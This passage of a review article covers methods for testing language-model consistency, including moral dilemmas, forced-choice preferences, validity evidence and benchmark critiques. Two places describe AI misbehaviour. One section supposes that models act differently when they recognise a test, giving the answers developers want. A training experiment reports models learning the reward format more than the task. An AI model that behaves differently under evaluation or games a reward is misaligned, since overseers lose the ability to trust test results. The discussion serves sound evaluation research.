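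People disagree about whether answering no to both questions is a mistake. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled, but advises against scheduling the same operation if it isn't. The patient's condition is identical in both cases, so the schedule seems a poor reason to change the advice.

The deer scenario is less clear-cut. Many people believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one, and someone who believes this can refuse to order the killing without feeling obliged to prevent it. The friend's role also changes, because a friend who has decided to act has made a judgment about the deer, and a driver who knows less about animals might reasonably defer to it. Lee and colleagues note that their measure doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better.

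Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people on 13 pairs of this kind and found a stronger omission bias in the models. Their comparison measures preference alignment, so a model with the same omission bias as people would match them but still fail OMIT's consistency test.

Prompts can change the bias without removing it. When Lee and colleagues had models reason step by step, or state a moral principle before answering, the models said no to both questions less often. Some of those answers became consistent, but others changed to yes on both questions. Asking a model to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed case, made omission bias worse on average.

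### Who is asking, and in what language

A good answer for a vet may differ from one for a child, but the facts in the two answers shouldn't conflict. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated each request with 100 different descriptions of the person asking. A program measured how similar the replies were in meaning. The models scored from 0.79 to 0.91, with Grok-3 the highest. Replies varied most on the job market and least on the leaders of the G7 countries.

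A model can get a low score without telling people conflicting things. If it gives one person five facts about wages and another five about unemployment, all ten can be true. Some of the difference between topics is also unrelated to who is asking, because there are thousands of facts about the job market to choose from but only seven national leaders in the G7. Similarity scores can also be high when answers conflict, because "unemployment rose" and "unemployment fell" differ by only one word.

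Each of the 100 requests on a topic came with a different person's description. Without repeated requests from the same person, a tester can't tell how much of the variation comes from the description and how much from chance. Banyas and colleagues also use the average score, 0.8656, as their benchmark threshold, so some models will fall below it however consistent they all are.

A model's answers can also change with the language of the prompt. For example, it may take "the government" in "Should the government raise the retirement age?" to mean a different government when the question is in Japanese. Moore and colleagues avoided this by keeping the country fixed when they translated questions between English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and found large models fairly consistent. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), which used driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment,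 found that the same model's preferences varied with the language of the prompt.

### Forced choices and abstentions

A forced choice can produce a preference that a model doesn't express when it has a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had estimated from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would save, for every pair of eleven countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries over others.

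Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely produces such preferences. The opposing view is that a neutral option can hide a real tendency. GPT-4o may have learned that valuing all lives equally is the acceptable answer, yet still favor some lives over others when it has to choose. If it had no such tendency, its forced choices should have been roughly even, since the test included both orders of every pair. Each country received 60 ratings, so chance would cause some unevenness, but Khan and colleagues describe noticeable preferences.

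The five-point scale measures whether a model expresses a preference for one life over another when it can decline to, while the four-point scale forces a choice and measures which way the model leans. That leaning could affect how a system ranks people for a scarce resource, but it may be too weak to affect anything else. It can't support exact exchange rates like those Mazeika and colleagues report.

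A tester can tell indifference from evasion by improving one of the options. Suppose a model answers "No preference" when asked whether to save one person from France or one from Japan. The tester then offers one person from France or two from Japan. A model that values the lives equally should choose the two. If the model still answers "No preference", it is probably avoiding the question. If it chooses the one person from France, its earlier answer was misleading.

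Models don't always abstain when they can. Huang described the moral dilemmas to models and asked what they would do, without offering any options. Two judge models read the replies and recorded the choice made in each. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and in those replies they always agreed on what it was. The choices also matched the models' numerical ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. A tester can therefore often avoid forced choices, but then has to check another model's reading of the replies.

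### Stated values and actual decisions

A model that says it values teamwork might still prefer a job applicant who boasts of working alone. Khan and colleagues tested for such preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote 600 cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and five models rated them. The ratings depended on the method. For example, asking the models for two or three sentences of reasoning changed their preference between long-term and short-term thinking far more than their preferences about hierarchy.

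They also gave the models the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and treated any resulting difference as instability. That is debatable, because some of the change may have been a sensible response to new information. In the prompt, the hiring manager's organization was "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favour applicants who think long-term, and the role had its largest effect on that preference.

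Rating a letter is closer to making a decision than answering a survey is, but the rating has no consequences. Bonagiri and colleagues cite a longer test, MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues that uses choose-your-own-adventure games to measure whether a model acts morally or maximises its reward. Comparing a model's stated values with its conduct would require a survey question to match each choice in the game.

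Tool use makes it harder to tell whether a model's actions match its stated preferences. Suppose a model answers that a driver should call a ranger to help a deer, but doesn't call when it controls the car's phone in a second test. It may give the deer less weight than its answer suggested. It may also have failed to operate the phone, been unsure whether it had permission, or shown omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. A tester could check whether the model can operate the phone by giving it an uncontroversial reason to call, such as booking a table. Omission bias is a particular concern with tools because doing nothing is always possible.

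Each turn of a conversation adds information, so a model may change its answer in response to something the user said. Moore and colleagues warn that long conversations could change models' behaviour in ways their tests can't predict. Huang's 1.35 million trials were all single questions without tools, so they don't show how the same models would act over a longer task. Fitted preferences aren't enough to predict this either, since offering models the rewards they preferred did little to improve their work in Zhou and Ackerman's study.

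### Stable indecision and unstable confidence

A model that favours killing the deer half the time may have only a weak preference each time, or a strong one that sometimes reverses. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases. A model writes five solutions to a problem, then compares them in pairs and picks the better one in each pair. Each trial uses four comparisons, chosen at random so that they link all five solutions. A program converts the verdicts into a percentage share for each solution, with larger shares for those judged better and a total of 100%.

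The measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is one solution's share. With two solutions, H is 0 if one has everything and 1 if they are level. Then

- indecision = the average of H over the trials
- instability = H of the average shares − indecision.

The table shows the result for two solutions and two trials.

| Judge | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Indecision | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
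| Stable and confident | 90–10 | 90–10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Stable and undecided | 50–50 | 50–50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unstable and confident | 90–10 | 10–90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The undecided judge and the unstable one both average 50–50, so the average alone can't tell them apart.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. Instability was associated with wrong answers, while indecision was often associated with right ones on reasoning tasks, perhaps because the model had several good solutions to choose from. Adding these measures to a simple check of whether the five answers agreed sometimes helped a little. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score for picking out questions the model reliably gets right rose from 0.942 to 0.950 on a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 0.839 to 0.742 on questions that mainly require looking up facts.

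Some of the measured instability may come from the method. Suppose a judge ranks the five solutions perfectly. A trial that compares the best solution with each of the others puts it first and makes the other four appear tied, while a trial that compares the worst with each of the others makes the top four appear tied. The shares change even though the judge's ranking stays the same. Running the procedure on a simulated perfect judge would show how much instability to subtract.

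The same formulas work for scenarios if each trial is a different wording of one question. High indecision means the model has no clear preference under any wording. High instability means the answer depends on the wording, and the tester should look for the words that change it.

### Splitting the variation by source

A test can separate these effects if it varies each factor independently and covers every combination. Suppose a tester asks about the deer in two wordings, with the options in both orders, before and after the vet's report. The model answers each of the eight versions ten times. The table shows how many of the ten answers to each version favour killing the deer.

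| Version | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Injured deer, "euthanize" | 9 | 6 |
| Injured deer, "put down" | 8 | 5 |
| Deer will recover, "euthanize" | 4 | 1 |
| Deer will recover, "put down" | 3 | 0 |

Of the 80 answers, 36 (45%) favour killing it, so the total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Each change divides the answers into two equal halves and contributes the square of half the difference between their proportions in favour. The remaining variance is between repeated runs of the same prompt.

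| Source | Share in favour of killing | Variance | Part of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet's report | 70% before, 20% after | 0.0625 | 25 |
| Printed order | 60% and 30% | 0.0225 | 9 |
| Wording | 50% and 40% | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Repeated runs | – | 0.1600 | 65 |

The vet's report accounts for 25% of the variation, which is desirable because the report should change the answer. The 9% from printed order is a fault. The effect of wording is too small to distinguish from chance, which alone would contribute about 0.002 to each of the first three rows. Most of the variation is between runs of identical prompts, and a single run per version could not have separated it from the other effects. The effects in this example add up, but with real data the tester would need another row for combinations, such as a wording that matters only when "No" comes first.

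The vet's report also catches a model that always says no, as a reversed question does in a logic test.

One dilemma can't represent a model's moral judgment, however many times a tester repeats it. Huang therefore calculates margins of error from the number of dilemmas, which is at most 18 in each comparison. The trials should also run close together, since Huang reports a case in the supplement where a model's behaviour changed but its name didn't.

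Disputed changes to a scenario, such as the friend who is about to act, belong in separate rows that show the direction of any change in the answers without marking it as a pass or fail. Readers who disagree about whether acts and omissions differ morally would score the same answers differently.

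## What makes such a benchmark valid?

A consistency benchmark is valid if its scores mainly reflect how rarely a model contradicts itself, rather than what it has memorised or how well it handles answer formats. This property is called construct validity, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described in 1955 for tests of traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity, four of which matter most here.

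| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Example from consistency testing |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover every important part of the property? | A suite made only of paraphrases misses contradictions that involve negation |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other tests of the same property? | Models that do well on CRTBench should also do well on ECF-Bench |
| Discriminant | Do the scores agree less with tests of other properties? | Consistency scores should track each other more closely than they track coding scores |
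| Criterion | Do the scores predict something that matters outside the test? | Forecasters with coherent probabilities should make better forecasts |

A benchmark needs more than one kind of evidence that it is valid. If a consistency suite actually measured general ability, its results would still agree with those of other consistency suites, because more capable models do better on almost everything. Only a comparison with tests of other properties would show that the suite was measuring the wrong thing.

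### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini cut the list to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

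| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it measures | 78.2 |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3 |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compares itself with similar benchmarks | 35.2 |
| Compares models with people | 32.4 |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0 |

Among benchmarks that define the property they measure, 47.8% measure one whose definition is disputed. Logical consistency is one such property, as Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition of it.

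A second expert checked 46 of the papers in the review, and the experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review also ends in 2024, before CRTBench, LogiConBench and Sage appeared.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the property and its parts
- keep other skills, such as following a format, from affecting the score
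- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task
- explain the limits of any reused data
- prepare for contamination, which happens when test questions end up in training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim that the test is valid

They also advise scoring each part of a property separately. This matters for consistency because a model can do well on one part and badly on another, as RoBERTa-large did on paraphrase and negation.

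As an example, they apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning. LogiConBench has a similar mismatch between its name and what it tests, since two of its three tasks concern statements given to the model rather than the model's own answers.

### What the suites leave out

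LogiConBench builds its statements from "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". It has no rules for "all" and "some", which CRTBench covers in 50 of its 350 families. Neither suite has a category for numbers, time or obligation, although contradictions about these are easy to write. For example, a room can't hold both more than 50 people and fewer than 40, and visitors can't be both required to sign in and allowed to skip it.

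Tests of preference coherence can also miss inconsistencies. Many show a model only two items at a time, which can reveal a cycle but not whether a third option changes the choice. These tests would miss a model that picks fish over steak but picks steak when the menu also includes salad. Similarly, a test that never mentions delays would miss a model that prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

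Some benchmark suites include questions that don't measure what the suite is named for. In one of the three tasks that Liu and colleagues use to study preferences, the model must say which of two events in a story happened later. That question has a correct answer, so it tests reading comprehension rather than preference.

### Too few models in common

To check convergent validity, a researcher needs results from several models on the same two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model tested on both CRTBench and LogiConBench, so their model rankings can't be compared.

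LogiConBench and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* evaluate three of the same models. The latter tests whether a model accepts its own work. In three of its tests, a model is told to write an answer with sound or faulty reasoning and later judges the result. The table compares the averages on those tests with the averages on LogiConBench's discriminative task, in which a model judges whether a labelling is consistent.

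| Model | Accepts its own work (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | LogiConBench, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.45 | 89 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. That would happen by chance one time in six, so it isn't strong evidence that the tests disagree. GPT-5 also did well on other tests in the same paper. But these results don't support the idea that both suites measure a single property called consistency.

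### Finding the abilities behind the scores

With enough models, researchers can estimate how many separate abilities lie behind a set of scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains the standard method, a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of scores, f is its list of hidden abilities, and e is error specific to each test. L contains the loadings, which show how strongly each score depends on each ability. If two tests measure consistency and a third doesn't, the first two should have positive loadings on the same ability, and the third should have a lower one.

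Suppose three tests have these loadings on two unrelated abilities:

| Test | General ability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.9 | 0 |

If all scores and abilities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each ability. For entailment and paraphrase it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76. For entailment and coding it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two correlations are almost the same, even though consistency plays no part in coding. But among models with equal general ability, the first would be 0.47 and the second 0. So a high correlation with coding doesn't rule out a separate ability to be consistent, but a researcher has to hold general ability constant to detect it.

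Kearns applied the method to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and geometry. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. In the ordinary factor model, one ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size explained almost half of the differences in that ability. Kearns suspects that the supposed ability is largely a stand-in for size.

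Kearns's own version, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence each ability and links ability to score by an S-shaped curve, because scores level off near the top and bottom. The three largest abilities then account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. This split seems to come mostly from the curve, since a version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns, however, presents the model as a way to remove the dominant ability by accounting for size.

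The structured model also predicted scores on new tasks somewhat better than an older method, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and one of the 19 tasks accounted for 70% of it.

Consistency suites have been tested on few models. CRTBench covers five and ConsistencyBench eighteen. Kearns cites a factor analysis of 29 models, but it fell short of the usual standards for fit. Researchers could check whether a separate consistency factor exists by running several consistency suites and a few general tests on hundreds of open models.

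### What LogiConBench's correlations mean

Chen et al. compared fourteen models' results on LogiConBench with the same models' results on five other benchmarks, which test coding (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (AIME), understanding of long texts (InfiniteBench and AA-LCR), and tool use (ACEBench). The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.79. They conclude that LogiConBench reflects abilities that models rely on in practice.

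The same correlations would appear if LogiConBench measured general ability. The correlations among the five outside benchmarks, calculated from the scores Chen et al. report for each model, range from 0.68 to 0.92 and average 0.84. LogiConBench's correlations with them average 0.67. This lower average could mean that LogiConBench measures something extra, or that its scores contain more noise, for instance from replies in the wrong format, since noise lowers every correlation.

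A partial correlation measures how closely two scores move together among models with the same score on a third test. The next table uses AIME as that third test. It combines the correlations that Chen et al. report with those calculated from their printed scores.

| Outside benchmark | Discriminative task: raw | AIME held constant | Enumerative task: raw | AIME held constant | Generative task: raw | AIME held constant |
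|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| InfiniteBench | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| AA-LCR | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| ACEBench | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

With fourteen models, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.55 to stand out from chance, and none of these does. Once a model's mathematics score is known, its LogiConBench score adds no clear information about its performance on coding, long texts or tool use. This favours the general-ability reading, but fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and AIME is only a rough measure of general ability.

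Scores on LogiConBench's own tasks don't correlate especially well with each other either. Chen et al. report correlations mostly above 0.6 between the discriminative and enumerative tasks, and interpret this as a sign of a shared reasoning ability. But both tasks correlate about as strongly with coding, so the cause could equally be general ability. Average scores on the generative task, in which models write their own statements, correlate at only about 0.35 with those on the discriminative task without examples.

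Chen et al. report a correlation of 0.74 with InfiniteBench, but averaging the published generative scores gives about 0.45. They may have combined the scores differently.

A better analysis would follow *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026). They studied whether translated versions of the MMLU exam can replace tests written in Swedish, Danish and three other languages. Using results from 29 models, they first predicted scores on the local test from each model's size and language skill, then added scores on the translated test to see whether the prediction improved.

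It improved predictions for Swedish entrance and licensing exams, explaining a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For questions about Swedish people and events, the improvement wasn't statistically significant, even though the two tests ranked the models in moderately similar order. Two tests can therefore correlate even if neither adds much to what size and general skill already predict.

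A researcher could test LogiConBench by predicting how often models contradict themselves in ordinary conversations, first from their size and general test scores, then with their LogiConBench scores added. If the added scores improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, the suite would be measuring something beyond general ability. If they didn't, a standard exam would predict contradictions just as well. The same method would test convergence if scores on another consistency suite were the outcome.

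### Do consistent models make fewer mistakes?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found that more consistent models made more medical mistakes. It covers ten models and 491 concepts, such as heart attack and Bayes' rule. In each of its twelve tests, a model produces something that meets a given requirement, then evaluates it. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then passes if it chooses that option when answering the new question.

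The second part of the study uses a collection of medical mistakes by language models that doctors had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, it records how often the model repeats the mistakes linked to that concept. The analysis fits

expected share of mistakes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C))),

where A is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept and C is its consistency. A positive β₂ means that consistent models make more of these mistakes. The estimate was 1.12, so a model whose consistency is 0.2 higher would have 25% higher odds of a mistake. If its chance of a mistake was 30%, it would rise to about 35%.

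This evidence is weaker than it might appear from the 440 combinations of model and concept, because the link exists only between the ten models. After adjusting for each model's overall level, β₂ fell to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant, so a model's consistency on a concept didn't predict whether it would make mistakes about that concept. Allowing for similarities within each model also raised the p-value for the main result to 0.036, and that correction tends to be too lenient with so few models.

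One of the twelve tests accounts for much of the link. It checks whether a model will write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. Omissions are also a common medical mistake, as when a model gives sensible advice but leaves out the warning signs that call for urgent care. Another explanation is a tendency to say yes, since a model that approves almost anything will often approve its own work. The paper acknowledges that its tests don't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

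In forecasting and judging, by contrast, the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found a similar link between consistency and accuracy for single answers. That result supports using contradictions to flag answers for review, but not choosing a model for a hospital because it has the highest consistency score.

For preferences, consistency may matter less than agreement with people, which was the better guide to ranking quality in Liu and colleagues' sorting experiment.

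### Contamination and templates

Models can score highly by memorising a benchmark's questions. Bean and colleagues advise keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes the benchmark easy to find in training data. They note that models do much worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, which suggests that the original questions were in the models' training data.

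In a consistency test, contamination can also inflate the gap between accuracy and consistency. Suppose each set contains a base question and four linked questions, and a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. It gets the whole set right 33% of the time, 47 points below its accuracy on the base question. If it then memorises only the base questions, its accuracy on them rises to 100% and it gets 41% of the sets right. The gap grows to 59 points, although the model reasons no worse than before.

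Suites that generate new questions avoid this problem, but models can still learn the patterns in those questions. Chen et al. acknowledge that LogiConBench's templates limit the variety of its language. They also observe that large models translate the sentences into symbols before solving the problem, while small models paraphrase it and jump to a conclusion. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at turning sentences such as "First, A. Second, B." into formulas. People rarely speak that way, so the score may not predict how well a model performs in conversation.

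### Training on the test

Developers can also train a model on the kind of question used in a benchmark. Chen et al. did this in a small experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their rule gave 1 point for the right answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that used the permitted words, and 0.2 for anything else. A model that guessed between the two possible labels would average 0.75, so it could get most of the reward by learning the format.

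After this training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.5% on sets of two statements, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model in the main test. On sets of five, it scored 32.0%, compared with 31.8%. Chen et al. describe small but consistent gains, yet the trained Qwen-2.5-7B scored lower on every set size than the untrained version did in the main test. The two tests may have used different versions or prompts. Chen et al. also found little improvement on other benchmarks and attribute the limited gains partly to the models learning the reward pattern.

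Testers can check whether consistency training generalizes by leaving some logical relations out of it. For example, if a developer trains a model on paraphrase and negation, a tester can check whether it also improves on transitivity. REPAIR shows that improvement may not carry over, since training judges to pick the better summary didn't make them more consistent when asked for the worse one.

### Models that recognise a test

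A model might also change its behaviour when a prompt looks like a test. Random nouns, lettered options and orders to reply with one word are all clues. The model might then reason more carefully in a logic test than it would for an ordinary user, and in a test of values it might give the answer it predicts its developers want.

To check for this, a tester could put the same choice into ordinary work, such as asking a model that claims to value all patients equally to draft a clinic's waiting list. If the model chose differently, it might have recognized the original as a test, but the new setting could also have changed its choices. A third version could keep the waiting list and add only the clues, such as lettered options and a note that the request is part of an evaluation. Any difference between the two waiting lists would come from the clues.

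### What standard testing requires

To make scores on a consistency benchmark comparable, laboratories need to fix and publish:

- the exact prompts, including the order of the options and whether linked questions share a conversation
- the harness, which is the software that sends the prompts and reads the replies
- the model version, the date, the temperature and the level of reasoning effort
- the rule for passing a set, and the scores of simple strategies such as always answering "yes"
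- every reply, so that others can check the scoring

Official guidance, such as the documents from NIST and NAAIMES, is more useful for standardizing how tests are run than for showing that they are valid.

The OpenLLM Leaderboard, the source of Kearns's data, ran 4,576 open models through the same public harness and published results that developers couldn't later change. It stopped accepting models in March 2025 because its tests no longer covered the newest abilities.

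Its harness also shows how the method of selecting answers can affect what a test measures. On BIG-Bench Hard, it took each model's most probable option as the answer, so every answer was valid. This prevents format errors from lowering scores, but it forces a choice on every question. A consistency suite run this way couldn't detect a model that would otherwise abstain.

### Five suites compared

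The table applies the four kinds of validity to five suites.

| Suite | Content | Convergent | Discriminant | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiConBench (Chen et al.) | Five logical operators, without "all" or "some" | Weak: about 0.35 between judging labels and writing consistent statements | Weak: no clear link to other skills once mathematics is held constant | Compared only with other benchmarks |
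| Tests of a model's own work (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*) | Twelve ways to check one concept at a time | Opposite order to LogiConBench on three tests, with three shared models | The link to mistakes remains after allowing for exam accuracy | More consistent models made more medical mistakes |
| Forecasting checks (Paleka and colleagues) | Ten rules of probability, on questions that resolved within months | A separate search for Dutch books also tracked forecasting accuracy | Only slightly better than a general exam at predicting accuracy | Correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with forecasting accuracy |
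| Sage (Feng and colleagues) | Order and cycles in choices between two answers | Its two scores largely repeat each other | A judge that always prefers the longer answer gets a perfect score | Correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with accuracy on two judge benchmarks |
| PPE (Frick and colleagues) | Votes by Chatbot Arena users, plus questions with answer keys | Its best judge ranked models almost as the votes did (0.97) | One prompt change added 9 points on correctness but 2 on agreement with votes | Correlation of 0.77 with Arena scores after training, from nine reward models |
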